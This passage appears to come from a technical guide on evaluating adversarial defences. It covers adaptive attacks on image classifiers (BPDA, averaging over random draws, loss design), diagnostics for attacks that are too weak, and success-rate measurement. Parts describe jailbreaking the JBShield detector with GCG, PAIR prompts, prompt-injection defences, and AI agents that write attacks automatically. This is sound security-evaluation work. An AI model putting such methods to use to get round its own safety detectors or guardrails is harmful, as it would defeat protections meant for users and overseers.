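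That 0% comes from the defence's own developers and covers only the cases to which the attack applied. It also depends on what counts as an attack, since the threat model in *APEX* excludes harm that arises when a user authorises a reply to an email and an attacker controls what the reply says.

Narisetty and colleagues argue that confidence in all these designs is premature, because most of the headline results come from fixed attacks, as they did for the defences that later broke. They call for independent tests that cover several models, use both black-box and white-box methods, and let the attacker know the rules. In their own small trial with an open model, Qwen2.5-7B, Progent lowered the average attack success rate from 25.8% to 4.2%. An adaptive attack written by hand did no better, at 2.6%. But the adaptive attack used only one template on a weak model, and they point out that a stronger,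 optimised attack might do better.

An adaptive attack on such a design must either do harm through a permitted action or influence whatever writes the rules, because disguising an instruction doesn't help when a fixed rule forbids the action. The test cases have to make such attacks possible. Nasr and colleagues recommend choosing cases in which the text an agent reads can legitimately affect what it does next. If the plan never depends on that text, a failed attack only confirms what the design already guarantees.

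## How to build an adaptive attack

To build an adaptive attack, a tester has to find out what the defence does, work out why earlier attacks failed against it, and change the attack to match. The most detailed published guide is the 2020 study by Tramèr and colleagues. It covers thirteen defences, twelve for image classifiers and one for speech recognition, and records what the team suspected on reading each paper, what they tried and what finally worked. Known techniques were enough to break all thirteen, so the original tests had missed the weaknesses because of how their designers used existing tools.

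### The procedure

Tramèr and colleagues worked through each defence in the same way:

1. They read the paper and the source code, looking for reasons why the defence might still be vulnerable.
2. They wrote down hypotheses about why the attacks in the paper had failed.
3. They built the simplest attack that would exploit the suspected weakness. This meant choosing a loss and then a method of optimising it.
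4. They ran the attack, used the result to correct the hypotheses, and tried again.

The code matters because a paper may describe it wrongly. The Mixup Inference defence blends each image with other images and averages the classifier's answers. Its paper described one adaptive attack in the main text and a different one in the appendix. The code showed that the researchers had used the weaker attack, which made several complete adversarial images and averaged them. When Tramèr and colleagues included the blending in every step of the attack, accuracy fell from about 57% to 43.9%. The same network without the defence scored 42.5%.

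Simple attacks are easier to fix when they fail, because there are fewer possible causes. One detector, "Turning a Weakness into a Strength", rejects an image if random noise changes the classifier's answer too much, or if turning the image into an adversarial example takes too many steps. Its developers attacked it with a sum of four losses, which is hard to optimise because progress on one can undo progress on another. Tramèr and colleagues instead made an adversarial image that the classifier labelled with high confidence. They then used binary search along the straight line between that image and the original to find a point that passed both checks. On CIFAR-10 this reduced accuracy to 0%, and the detector rejected none of the images.

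### What to change in an attack

The study draws six themes from the thirteen cases. One is to attack the whole defence, including any step that cleans the input. The robust sparse Fourier transform defence compresses an image of a digit before classifying it. Its developers made adversarial images for the classifier alone and then compressed them, which destroyed the attack. They claimed over 75% accuracy when an attacker could change 55 pixels. An existing attack, run on the compression and the classifier together, had to change a median of only 14.8 pixels, about the same as for an undefended network.

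A complicated defence often depends on one part, so the attack can concentrate on that part. One classifier summed four terms for each class. Tramèr and colleagues found that only one of the terms varied much between classes. Running PGD on that term alone reduced accuracy below 5% on both MNIST and CIFAR-10.

The tester can also choose an easier objective. Causing any error may be hard to express as a single loss, but causing a particular error is simple to express, so the tester can target each wrong class in turn and keep the best result. Another option is to craft an input that produces nearly the same internal response in the network as an ordinary image of a different class, which helps against detectors.

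Whatever the objective, a higher loss should always mean a more successful attack. One defence had a separate detector for each class and chose the class whose detector gave the highest score. Its developers' attack maximised the highest score among the wrong classes. Suppose the right class scores 5 and the best wrong class scores 3. If the attack raises every score by 10, its loss rises from 3 to 13, but the right class still has the highest score, at 15. Even a perfect optimiser could therefore fail with this loss. Tramèr and colleagues instead targeted one wrong class at a time and raised its score relative to the highest score among the other classes, which reduced the defence's robust accuracy from 55% to 37%.

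This rule has exceptions. In a defence called EMPIR, three networks vote on the label. The average of their probabilities is a flawed loss because an attacker needs to win only two of the three votes. PGD on that average still cut accuracy to 1.5%, so there was no reason to build a better loss.

Sometimes the loss is sound but the search is too weak. It may need more steps, more starting points, or a method that doesn't rely on the exact gradient, as in the k-Winners-Take-All case below.

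The last theme concerns new defences combined with adversarial training. If the attack used in training is weak, the model learns to resist only weak attacks. ME-Net combined with adversarial training kept 32% accuracy under a proper attack, while the same network kept over 40% with adversarial training alone.

### Steps without a useful gradient

Many defences process the image in a way that has no useful slope, such as rounding its brightness values. Athalye and colleagues introduced a way round this called backward pass differentiable approximation, or BPDA. Let $g$ be the processing step and $f$ the classifier behind it. If $g$ changes the image only slightly, so that $g(x)\approx x$, then

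$$\nabla_x f(g(x))\Big|_{x=\hat{x}}\;\approx\;\nabla_x f(x)\Big|_{x=g(\hat{x})}$$

The attack processes the current image $\hat{x}$ as the defence would, computes the classifier's gradient at the processed image, and uses that gradient to update the unprocessed image.

The last section described a defence that rounds brightness values to the nearest multiple of 32. It rounds a pixel of 110 to 96, and the true gradient of the loss with respect to that pixel is zero. If the classifier's own gradient at 96 is positive, a brighter pixel would raise the loss, so BPDA increases the original pixel from 110 in small steps. The defence still rounds the pixel to 96 at first, but once the value passes 112 it rounds to 128.

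BPDA also works on a step inside the network. The gradient of a chain of $n$ steps is a product with one matrix of slopes, $J$, for each step. If step $i$ has no useful slope, the tester finds a smooth function $g$ that gives similar outputs and uses its matrix instead:

$$\nabla_x L\;\approx\;J_1^{\top}\cdots J_{i-1}^{\top}\;J_g^{\top}\;J_{i+1}^{\top}\cdots J_n^{\top}\,\nabla L$$

The $\nabla L$ on the right is the gradient of the loss with respect to the network's output. The attack still runs the real step $i$ to compute that output, and uses $g$ only for the gradient. If $g$ replaced the step in both places, the attack would be optimising against a different model. Athalye and colleagues tried this and found it completely ineffective against one defence and many times less effective against another. BPDA may need more iterations than ordinary PGD because its gradients are slightly inaccurate.

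The substitute has to resemble the real step. Tramèr and colleagues warn that BPDA works only on steps that are already almost differentiable. If a defence shuffled the pixels, for example, treating the shuffle as "no change" would apply each part of the gradient to the wrong pixel.

Some defences clean an image through a long series of computations, which makes gradients vanish or explode. For these defences, Athalye and colleagues instead write the image as $x=h(z)$, where $h$ is a smooth function whose outputs are left unchanged by the cleaning step $g$, so that $g(h(z))=h(z)$. The attack then searches over $z$ without computing a gradient through $g$.

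### Random steps

If a defence changes its input at random, the attack should raise the average loss over the random choices. Expectation over transformation, introduced earlier for printed objects, does this by averaging gradients. For a classifier $f_r$ that depends on a random choice $r$,

$$\nabla_x\,\mathbb{E}_r\big[L(f_r(x),y)\big]\;\approx\;\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\nabla_x L\big(f_{r_k}(x),y\big)$$

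where $r_1,\dots,r_n$ are separate random draws.

A small example shows why one draw isn't enough. Suppose a defence shifts each image at random, and the slope of the loss for one pixel is +3 on 40% of shifts and −1 on the other 60%. The average slope is $0.4\times3-0.6\times1=0.6$, so the attack should make the pixel brighter. But PGD with an $\ell_\infty$ budget uses only the sign of the slope, so with one draw per step it would darken the pixel in about 60% of steps and end up moving the wrong way, however long it ran. The average of 10 draws is negative about 17% of the time, and the average of 40 draws about 2% of the time. The tester has to average the slopes before taking the sign, because a vote among the 40 signs would usually go the wrong way.

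ME-Net, which deletes random pixels and reconstructs the image from the rest, shows how much averaging over random draws can matter. Tramèr and colleagues first repeated the developers' own attack, which used BPDA with one random draw per step, and got similar results, with 35% accuracy for the ordinary version and 50% for the adversarially trained one. Averaging over 40 draws at each step reduced these figures to 15% and 32%, but took about 40 times as much computation per step.

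### Two defences from claim to break

**k-Winners-Take-All** keeps the $k$ largest values after each layer of the network and sets the rest to zero. With $k=2$, the values (0.9, 0.50, 0.49, 0.1) become (0.9, 0.50, 0, 0). If a tiny change to the image raises the third value to 0.51, the result is (0.9, 0, 0.51, 0), which may lead to quite a different answer. The developers wanted these jumps because they make gradients useless to an attacker. For CIFAR-10 images with a budget of 8/255, they claimed 13.1% accuracy for a network with this change alone and 50.0% for one that also had adversarial training.

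The defense's original evaluation included gradient attacks of 20 to 40 steps and attacks transferred from a separately trained copy of the network, but no gradient-free attack on the defended network itself. Tramèr and colleagues began with 400 steps of PGD. The loss jumped up and down without improving reliably, and the attack seemed to find adversarial examples by chance. They then plotted the loss along a random direction from an image. Even for changes of less than 0.1%, the loss stayed nearly flat, jumped, and stayed flat again. A gradient describes only the flat stretch where it is computed, so it can't be used to predict the next jump.

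They guessed that the average slope over a wider area would be more useful. At each step, their final attack estimated this slope from 20,000 random changes to the image, with a standard deviation equal to the budget. After 100 steps, accuracy was 0% for the ordinary version and 0.16% for the adversarially trained one. This takes about two million runs of the network per image, which is feasible for a tester with a copy of the model but not for an outsider with a limited number of queries. The result refutes the developers' claim of white-box robustness.

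**"The Odds are Odd"** is a detector. It assumes that noise disturbs adversarial images more than ordinary ones. If $y$ is the class the network predicts and $z_i$ is the logit of class $i$, the detector computes

$$\bar{\Delta}_{y,i}(x)=\mathbb{E}_{\delta}\big[\big(z_i(x+\delta)-z_y(x+\delta)\big)-\big(z_i(x)-z_y(x)\big)\big]$$

where $\delta$ is random noise. This is how much of its lead over class $i$ the predicted class loses, on average, when noise is added. The detector rejects the image if the loss is too large for any $i$.

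Suppose the predicted class of an ordinary image leads by 8 without noise and by 7 with it, a loss of 1. PGD pushes the network towards extreme confidence, so the lead might be 40 without noise and 25 with it, a loss of 15. Carlini and Wagner's attack looks for the smallest change that works and stops just past the decision boundary, where the lead might be only 0.1. Noise might turn that lead into a deficit of 6, a loss of 6.1. A detector that flags losses above 3 would catch both attacks. The developers also combined PGD with averaging over noise, but the network was still overconfident on the resulting images, and they claimed to detect 71.4% of them.

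Tramèr and colleagues concluded that a successful image must be about as confident and about as stable under noise as an ordinary one. They took an ordinary image $x_t$ from another class and changed $x$ until its logits matched:

$$\min_{x'}\;\|z(x')-z(x_t)\|_2^2$$

The altered images always fooled the classifier, and the detector caught only 17% of them, or 10% in a version that used ten kinds of noise. When the attack also averaged this loss over random noise, the detection rate fell to 0%, below the rate at which the detector rejects ordinary images. The developers' own averaging had failed because they combined it with the wrong objective. The attack is probably weaker against networks with adversarial training, where it is hard to match another image's logits within the budget, so the same detector might do better on such a network.

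### Adapting attacks to language models

The same procedure applies to a language model, but the pipeline usually has more parts. A customer-support agent may have a filter on incoming text, a model, a filter on replies and a limit on payments. The tester should run every attempt through all of them. The attack's score should measure how close each attempt came to the attacker's goal and how close it came to being blocked. Without the second measure, the search can't get better at passing the filters. The people or programs that write the attacks also need a description of the defences, like the one that helped the attacker against MELON.

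*Revisiting JBShield* (Derya and Sunar, 2026) tested these ideas on JBShield, a defence against jailbreaks. JBShield computes two scores from the model's internal activations, one for harmful content and one for signs of a known type of jailbreak, and flags a prompt only if both are high. A second component then alters the activations to make a safe reply more likely. JBShield's developers had reported a 0% success rate for attacks based on GCG, the token search described earlier, even after adapting them to the defence, but they didn't describe the adapted loss in detail or publish its code.

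Derya and Sunar attacked the open model Llama-3-8B with 100 harmful requests, using three kinds of loss: one that only weakened the model's tendency to refuse, one that only evaded the detector, and one that did both. They calculated success rates only over the requests for which the search produced a finished attack text. The last column below recalculates these rates over all 100 requests. Each row gives the best setting in their main tests.

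| What the loss targets | Finished attack texts | Successes among finished texts | Successes among all 100 requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's refusals | 98 | 6.1% | 6 |
| The detector | 94 | 50.0% | 47 |
| Both | 88 | 53.4% | 47 |
| Both, with JBShield's second component switched on | 88 | 30.7% | 27 |

An attack that ignored the detector nearly always failed, so testing with it alone would have supported the developers' claim. Over all 100 requests, the combined loss did no better than the loss that targeted only the detector, though Derya and Sunar present the combined loss as the strongest of the three. The drop from 47 to 27 shows that testing the detector alone would have made the product look weaker than it is, which is why the whole pipeline belongs in the test.

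JBShield needs both scores to be high, so an attacker has to lower only one. When the attack gave equal weight to lowering both, its success rate fell from 50.0% to 14.2%, which supports the advice to concentrate on one score. Resetting the defence's thresholds with different numbers of examples didn't protect it much, and the combined attack still succeeded on 43.6% to 64.1% of finished texts. All these results come from one small model.

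### Can adaptive attacks be automated?

Tramèr and colleagues argue that no fixed tool can test every defence, because for any given attack, somebody can build a weak defence that happens to stop it. AutoAttack, the standard set of four image attacks, had been run on four of the thirteen defences they studied. On two of the four, it succeeded only partly, while their own attacks broke the defence completely. AutoAttack also can't be applied directly to defences that detect and reject adversarial images.

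Yao, Bielik and colleagues (2021), in *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses*, responded with a tool that automates part of the work. Adaptive AutoAttack searches combinations of known parts: attack algorithms and their settings, losses, and changes to the network that make it easier to attack. It first tries BPDA at every possible place in the network and tries deleting layers. It uses the best altered network to compute attacks but checks every result on the original. It then tests many combinations of algorithm and loss on a small sample of images, repeatedly keeping the best quarter and doubling the sample until one combination is left. The next search covers only the images that the earlier attacks failed on, so the tool produces a sequence of attacks that complement one another.

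On 10 of 24 defences, the tool found between 3.0% and 50.8% more adversarial examples than AutoAttack, and it did about as well or slightly better on the rest. Yao and colleagues accept that it can't invent a new kind of attack, but see it as a way to spare experts the trial and error. *Practical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness via Adaptive Auto Attack* presents a different tool with almost the same name. That tool makes a standard attack about ten times faster by choosing better starting points and giving up on difficult images, but it doesn't redesign the attack for the defence.

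The argument against fixed tools applies less to an AI agent that reads each defence and writes a new attack for it, as a person would. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) gave language-model agents the code of 51 real defences for image classifiers and 24 simplified ones written as exercises. A defence counted as broken if the agent cut the classifier's accuracy to less than half its original value. The best agent on the real defences broke 11 of the 51 (about 21%), and the best on the exercises, which used a different model, broke 18 of the 24 (75%).

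Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best agent on the real defences, got 31 of the 51 to run in the form an attack needs. It obtained gradients for 22, a working one-step attack for 13 and a working PGD attack for 11. Of its 40 failures, 20 came before it began to attack and had more to do with awkward code than with the defence. No model broke any of the 16 defences written for an obsolete version of the TensorFlow software library. The later failures were closer to what Tramèr and colleagues had in mind. In one case the agent replaced a missing gradient with the sum of the image's pixels, which gives the attack no useful direction, and it never found a way round masked gradients once it had reached the PGD stage. The newest of these models dates from early 2025, so the results don't show the limit of what current agents can do.

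Results from 2026 are stronger, although for a narrower task. *Claudini*, whose agents wrote the new token searches described earlier, argues that every test of a defence should now include a search of this kind. Ordinary tuning software made 100 attempts to improve the settings of each of 25 existing methods, and the agent's sixth algorithm already beat the best of these results. Most of the agent's progress came from combining and tuning existing methods, and new ideas were rare. The researchers also gave the agents a loss, so the agents only had to find a better way to minimise it, whereas in the JBShield case most of the gain came from changing the loss.

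Automated tools are currently better at searching for attacks than at diagnosing a defence's weaknesses. In 2025, Nasr and colleagues observed that human experts still routinely found attacks on language models where automated methods had failed. It makes sense to run the automated search first and have a person study any defence that survives, because a failed search shows only that the defence resists combinations of known methods.

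### When to stop

A search for attacks has no natural end, so the tester has to decide when to stop. This is easiest when an attack has already refuted the claim. If a contract requires 60% robust accuracy and an attack reduces it to 40%, the system has failed, and further work is worthwhile only if someone needs to know how weak the system is. Tramèr and colleagues didn't try to reduce every defence to 0%. A tester can also stop once the defended system does no better than the undefended one, as nearly happened with Mixup Inference.

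If the defence holds up, the tester has to show that more effort would change little. Results that stop improving are some evidence of this, but they can mislead. A defence that trains several networks to disagree with one another had a claimed accuracy of 48.4%, based partly on attacks of only 10 steps. This is what happened as Tramèr and colleagues strengthened the attack:

| Change to the attack | Accuracy |
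|---|---|
| PGD steps three times as large | 26% |
| 50 steps | 20% |
| 250 steps | 10% |
| More than 250 steps | 10% |
| 250 steps, repeated three times from random starting points | 7% |
| A different attack on the surviving images, starting from a misclassified image | 5% |
| The same attack, repeated a few times | 0% |

A tester who stopped when extra steps no longer helped would have reported 10%. The results should therefore level off with more steps, with more starting points, and with an attack that works on a different principle.

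It also helps to have a reason why the remaining accuracy might be real. The defence with one detector per class still had 37% robust accuracy when Tramèr and colleagues stopped attacking it. They thought this was close to the true figure because the defence was simple and showed no sign of masked gradients, and their attack was also simple, so it was unlikely to contain mistakes. Doubling the number of steps and using 10 starting points also lowered accuracy by only one more percentage point. Their attack on the full ME-Net defence reduced accuracy to 15%. A much lower result was unlikely, because they couldn't get accuracy below 10% even when they attacked the network without its image-processing step.

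The search often stops because time or money has run out, which isn't evidence that the defence is strong. Derya and Sunar designed a replacement for JBShield and attacked it knowing exactly how it works. Their best attack succeeded on 7 of 100 requests. They allowed 600 rounds of search per request, and the average request used 514.5, so most searches probably reached the limit. The successful ones took only 181 rounds on average, which suggests that a higher limit would add few successes. But both of their adapted attacks were versions of GCG. When they tried prompts written by PAIR, which uses a language model to write readable jailbreaks, the new defence missed 21 of 50, even though the prompts hadn't been adapted to it. That test didn't show how many of the 21 would also get a harmful reply. PAIR is still the obvious attack to adapt next, and it is too early to stop testing at 7% until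 someone has done so.

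## How to tell whether an attack was too weak

When an attack fails, the tester can examine the attack as well as the system. Some results can't come from a working attack, so a tester who sees such a result knows the attack is faulty, even if nobody has built a better one.

### Checks with a known answer

The 2019 guide by Carlini and colleagues lists checks of this kind and gives the reason for each.

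An attack that takes many steps can do everything a one-step attack can, so it should succeed at least as often. If it doesn't, the guide suggests plotting the loss after each step for a single input. The loss should move fairly steadily in the attacker's favour. If it jumps about, a smaller step size may help.

A larger perturbation budget allows every change that a smaller one does, so an attack's success rate should never fall as the budget grows. The tester can check this with a success-against-budget curve, which plots the success rate at each budget. The tabular attack CAA became less successful at a larger budget on one of the credit-scoring networks described earlier.

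At the large-budget end of the curve, the tester knows in advance how well the attack should do. With an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, an attacker can turn every image into the same plain grey. No classifier can then do better than guessing, which gives 10% accuracy with ten equally common classes. With no limit, the attacker can replace each image with one from another class, so an attack that succeeds on fewer than 100% of images is too weak.

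If doubling the number of steps raises the success rate, the search had not finished. Carlini and colleagues point out that hardly any real attacker could compute 100 steps but not 1,000, so the tester has no reason to stop early. On CIFAR-10 or ImageNet with a budget of 8/255, white-box attacks generally converge within 100 to 1,000 steps, though attacks on some defences have needed a million. Black-box attacks may need more than 100,000 queries.

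White-box attacks have more information than black-box attacks, so they should succeed on every input that black-box attacks break. If a gradient-free attack breaks inputs that a gradient attack missed, the guide advises looking for something those inputs have in common. The guide also suggests random search as an even simpler comparison, with a few hundred thousand random changes tried on each of about a hundred inputs. If any of these changes works where the real attack failed, the real attack needs improvement.

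Finally, the attack should work on a similar model without the defence. If it fails there too, the defence didn't cause the failure. If the defence relies on randomness, the tester can fix the random choice at one value, get the attack working, and then restore the randomness. The tester should also try a newly written attack on defences that others have already broken.

Carlini and colleagues warn that their list is "neither necessary nor sufficient" for a complete evaluation. They think that completely ineffective defences could pass every check, and note that some of the strongest defences of the time did not pass them all. They included each item because it would have exposed a flaw in several published evaluations, so the list reflects past mistakes and may miss new ones. A check can also mislead, as with the ensemble defence in the last section, where extra steps had stopped helping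 although the attack was still too weak.

Some checks are also more conclusive than others. A success rate that falls as the budget grows always means the attack missed inputs that would have worked, but if a black-box attack outperforms it on only one or two inputs, that may be chance.

### A worked diagnosis

The table shows invented results for a defended image classifier. All the attacks had the same perturbation budget and ran on the same 100 images, which the classifier labels correctly when unaltered.

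| Attack | Images broken |
|---|---|
| One-step attack (FGSM) | 40 |
| 100-step attack (PGD) | 35 |
| Black-box attack (Square Attack, 5,000 queries) | 55 |
| Either of the two gradient attacks | 45 |
| Any of the three attacks | 69 |
| 100-step attack with the defence switched off | 100 |

A tester who ran only the 100-step attack would report 65% robust accuracy. Together, the three attacks show that the true figure is at most 31%, and probably lower, because two checks failed. The 100-step attack missed 10 images that the single-step attack broke, and the black-box attack broke 24 images that neither gradient attack did.

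The last row makes a basic coding error unlikely, since the same program succeeds on every image once the defence is off. The defence most likely masks its gradients, so one large step sometimes lands on an adversarial example by luck, while many small steps get stuck near the original image. Alternatively, the 100-step attack might have found adversarial examples but kept going and returned later images that no longer worked.

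To distinguish between these explanations, the tester reruns the 100-step attack on the 34 images that it missed but another attack broke, and records the loss, the length of the gradient and the predicted label at every step. Each of these images is known to have an adversarial example within the budget, so every failure results from a weakness in the attack.

### Indicators of attack failure

Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021), in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, turned records like these into six automatic warnings:

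| Indicator | What triggers it | First repair to try |
|---|---|---|
| Unavailable gradients | The gradient is zero, or computing it causes an error | Approximate the faulty step (BPDA) |
| Unstable predictions | At 100 random points very close to the image, the loss differs by 10% or more on average | Average over many random draws |
| Silent success | An image along the way fools the model, but the returned image doesn't | Return the best image found |
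| Incomplete optimisation | The last 10 steps account for at least 1% of the total improvement in the loss | More steps or larger ones |
| Transfer failure | The image fools a substitute model but not the real system | Attack the whole system |
| Unconstrained attack failure | The attack fails even with no limit on the change | A different loss |

The tester checks the first two indicators on about ten images before running the attack, because a problem with either would make a full run pointless. The tester gets the next three from the full run. If none of them explains a failure, the tester tries the unlimited attack on ten images.

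Pintor and colleagues found the silent success bug in the PGD code of four widely used attack libraries: Foolbox, CleverHans, ART and Torchattacks. It affected 23% of the images when they reconstructed the original test of k-Winners-Take-All, the defence with the jumping loss described in the last section.

They repeated the original tests of seven defences on 100 images each, and every test triggered at least one indicator. After the repairs, measured robust accuracy fell from 32–95% to 0–9%. Two tests that they considered sound triggered no indicators. Most of the seven defences were already known to be weak, so the best evidence that the indicators help comes from Deep Neural Rejection, which nobody had broken before. Its accuracy fell from 75% to 3%. k-Winners-Take-All still had 9% accuracy and two active indicators after the repairs. Those indicators were informative too, because Tramèr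 and colleagues' stronger attack had reduced its accuracy to practically zero.

The last indicator may raise false alarms. Pintor and colleagues applied it to six newer models, five of them from the public ranking RobustBench. It flagged all six, and they concluded that the evaluations were unreliable. But later attacks, such as CR Attack, have lowered the figures for RobustBench models only slightly. This suggests that an attack that gets stuck when it has no limit can still work well within a small budget. Pintor and colleagues also stress that a test with no warnings may still have missed a stronger attack.

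Auto-ART, an open-source testing program by the independent researcher Talluri, also checks for masked gradients before it runs its attacks. Its main signal is an average gradient length above 0.1. The other two are a large gap between white-box and black-box results and high sensitivity to noise. The program issues a warning when at least two of the three signals are present. Talluri reports that it detected masking in 11 of 12 configurations known to mask gradients (92%). However, Talluri chose the gradient-length threshold to reach that rate on the same 12 configurations, reports no false-alarm rate, and tested only CIFAR-10 models.

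The main signal in Talluri's gradient check, long gradients, is also questionable. Pintor and colleagues' first indicator detects gradients of zero, which a check for long gradients alone would miss. Among ten models from RobustBench, Talluri's check flagged the two with the lowest robust accuracy. This is weak evidence of masking, because masking makes robust accuracy look too high. A stronger attack that lowered the measured robust accuracy of those two models would be convincing evidence.

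Auto-ART also ranks models without attacking them, by measuring how well the network's internal representation separates the classes. On the same ten models, this ranking agreed fairly well with AutoAttack's (rank correlation 0.82, where 1 is perfect agreement). Talluri says the method is about 30 times faster than AutoAttack, but gives AutoAttack's running time as 360 seconds per model in one place and 1,080 to 5,420 seconds in another. Because the ranking involves no attack, it can't show whether an attack was too weak, but it may help a tester decide which model to examine first.

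### Planting an adversarial example

In the worked diagnosis, the tester knew that the 34 images had adversarial examples because other attacks had found them. When every attack fails, the tester has no such images. Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, solve this problem by altering the model so that an adversarial example must exist. For each test image, the procedure is:

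1. Draw random altered versions of the image, some well inside the perturbation budget and some exactly at its limit.
2. Run them all through the defended network except for its last layer.
3. Train a new last layer that gives one label to the original and the inner versions and another label to the versions at the limit. If it can't separate them perfectly, skip this image.
4. Run the original attack on the modified network and see whether it finds an image within the budget that gets the second label.

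Every version at the limit is now an adversarial example, so an adequate attack should succeed nearly every time. Zimmermann and colleagues set the pass mark at a 95% success rate.

The test also needs a control, because random changes might find the planted examples just as easily. For a 20-step attack, the tester tries 20 random images within the budget. If the attack succeeds 98% of the time, the test is meaningful when random changes succeed 10% of the time, but too easy when they succeed 90% of the time. Zimmermann and colleagues advise starting with the hardest version of the test and making it easier until the attack almost always succeeds, then comparing the attack with random changes. If the attack doesn't get a near-perfect score on any version, it has failed the test.

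Defences that reject suspicious images need two tests. The first uses planted examples that the detector accepts. An attack that ignores the detector might still pass this test, because the detector may reject very little on the modified task. The second test therefore requires the attack to find an image that the detector rejects instead.

Zimmermann and colleagues applied the method to 13 peer-reviewed defences, and the original evaluations of 11 of them failed. Nobody had previously broken two of these defences. For one of the two, the attack found the planted example only 4% of the time, and the code let some of the network's internal statistics change during the attack. When these statistics were frozen and the attack ran for 75 steps instead of 20, it found every planted example, and the defence's robust accuracy fell from the claimed 60.15% to 1% or less. The other was a detector,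 and a new attack cut its accuracy from 99% to below 12%.

These results show that the test catches most bad evaluations, but not all, since the two that passed were also flawed. In one, the attack tried to move images away from the model's predicted label rather than the correct label, so when the model was already wrong, the attack sometimes corrected it. The test can't reveal this error, because the modified network always labels the original image correctly. In the other, random changes succeeded more than 75% of the time, so the test was too easy. The results don't mean that 85% of all published evaluations are too weak, because 11 of the 13 defences had been broken before the study.

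An attack can fail and still be useful. Four of the improved attacks that broke these defences scored below 95%, which suggests that even stronger ones exist.

### The same attack in different software

A sound algorithm can also do badly because of its code or default settings. Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024), in *AttackBench*, compared 102 implementations of 20 gradient attacks on image classifiers, allowing each at most 2,000 passes through the network per image. For every image, they took the smallest harmful change that any implementation had found. Together these changes give the accuracy curve of an imagined best attack. They then scored each implementation by how close it came to that curve:

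$$\xi=\frac{\rho\,\epsilon_0-A}{\rho\,\epsilon_0-A^*}$$

Here $\rho$ is the model's accuracy with no attack, and $\epsilon_0$ is the budget at which the best attack makes the model misclassify every image. $A$ and $A^*$ are the areas under the accuracy curves for the implementation and the best attack, up to $\epsilon_0$. If $\rho$ is 0.9, $\epsilon_0$ is 10, $A$ is 4.5 and $A^*$ is 3, the score is 4.5/6, or 75%.

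The most striking case was APGD, the improved version of PGD used in AutoAttack. On CIFAR-10 with an $\ell_1$ budget, the original code scored 90.9% on average, while the version in the ART library scored 26%. ART defaulted to five random starts instead of one, which used up the allowed passes before the search could try smaller changes. Extra starts normally make an attack stronger, so the gap depends partly on the benchmark's limit on passes.

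The original code isn't always the safer choice. On ImageNet, it scored 36.2% with an $\ell_2$ budget and 39.1% with an $\ell_\infty$ budget, compared with 95.9% and 97% for the version in another library, AdvLib. The two versions used different losses by default, which may explain the difference.

*Evaluating the Evaluators*, a later summary of this work, warns against using attack code without validating it, especially where safety or regulation is at stake. A simple precaution is to run the code on a public model whose robust accuracy is known. If the published figure is 60% and the tester gets 75%, the tester should fix the code or settings before attacking anything else. No implementation scored 100%, which is another reason to combine several. The scores are also relative, because the hypothetical best attack they are measured against includes only what the tested implementations found.

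### Checking attacks on text and records

Nearly all this evidence comes from images, but Pintor and colleagues also tried their indicators on two malware detectors and a system that recognises spoken words. The attack on the Windows malware detector left it with 26% accuracy and triggered three indicators. Silent success affected 12% of the programs, so returning the best version of each program would presumably have lowered accuracy to about 14%. The researchers had to adapt only the second indicator, because program bytes have no natural distance between them.

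For attacks on language models, the number of queries can take the place of the perturbation budget. The tester plots the share of cases broken against the number of queries. If the curve is still rising when the attack ends, the attack stopped too soon. In Anthropic's figures for coding agents, cited earlier, the attack success rate was still rising between ten attempts and a hundred, so even a hundred may not show the full risk. If the search keeps producing nearly the same text, a flat curve is only weak evidence of robustness.

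Random restarts help to tell these situations apart. Suppose a tester runs an attack five times on the same 100 cases, with a different random seed each time, and the running total of broken cases is 30, 38, 41, 42 and 42. More runs of the same kind will probably add little, and the tester should try another method. If the fifth run instead breaks six new cases, it is too early to stop.

A chatbot or agent has no obvious equivalent of an unlimited perturbation, but the tester can still check that an attack could succeed. For the customer-support agent, the tester can remove the refund rules from a copy and ask it directly for a refund, as an ordinary user would. If the test records no payment, the refund tool or the success check is broken, and a 0% success rate for the real attack would not be evidence that the agent is robust.

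Testers also need to check the attack against a target it should be able to beat. The easiest target is the same system with its defence switched off. AgentDojo's fixed attack failed this check on GPT-5 Mini.

A tester can also plant a weakness in a copy of the system and check whether the attack finds it, as Zimmermann and colleagues did for images. The copy of a spam filter could let through any message that uses certain ordinary phrases, and the copy of a loan model could approve one unusual but possible combination of income and card balance. Random valid changes should rarely find the weakness, but a search should be able to approach it gradually. A random password would be a poor choice because no partial guess scores better than another. An attack that succeeds on the copy may still fail on the real system.

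For tabular attacks, the tester should check how many of the final records are invalid. Suppose an attack fails on 80 loan applications. If 60 of the altered records fooled the model but broke a domain constraint, the search handled the constraints badly and the result is little evidence about the model. If 70 were valid and the model still rejected them, the failure is better evidence of robustness. It also helps to run the attack without the constraints. Removing a constraint never helps the defender, so if the attack then fools the model less often, even with invalid records counted, the search is weak.

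When the search fails, people should try the remaining cases, because they may find attacks that it missed, as they did in Nasr and colleagues' contest. If a person succeeds where the search failed, the search was too weak, just as a gradient attack is too weak if a black-box attack beats it. The tester can add that person's text to the search's starting attempts and find out why the search hadn't produced anything like it. For a loan model, a fraud investigator can suggest changes to a record instead. Human failures are harder to interpret, because a few people with only an afternoon and no description of the defence may have missed an attack that works.

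## Counting successes and comparing results

After running the attacks, the tester has to summarize the results as a number, usually the attack success rate (ASR). For a language model, the same attack can have very different ASRs depending on how many tries are allowed and who or what judges whether a reply is harmful.

### What a success rate estimates

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, liken a success rate to the survival rate in a clinical trial. Doctors use the survival rate among a trial's patients to estimate what would happen to other patients. Similarly, people use the success rate of the attacks in a test to estimate how vulnerable a system is in general. What the success rate estimates depends on the goals that the test prompts represent, the conditions of the attack (such as the attacker's access and the model's settings),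 the judge's criterion for success, and how the tester combines several attempts at one goal into a single result.

Two success rates are comparable if they estimate quantities that make sense to compare, which Chouldechova and colleagues call conceptual coherence, and if each rate measures its own quantity accurately, which they call measurement validity. Comparing two-year survival on one drug with three-year survival on another lacks conceptual coherence, however many patients took part.

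A published comparison of two jailbreaks made this mistake. Generation Exploitation, which varies the settings a model uses to choose its words, had a success rate of 89% on a Llama 2 model, compared with 31% for the token search GCG. But Generation Exploitation could pick the best of 392 replies to each request, while GCG got only one. If each reply has a 1% chance of being harmful, the chance of at least one harmful reply in 392 is 98%.

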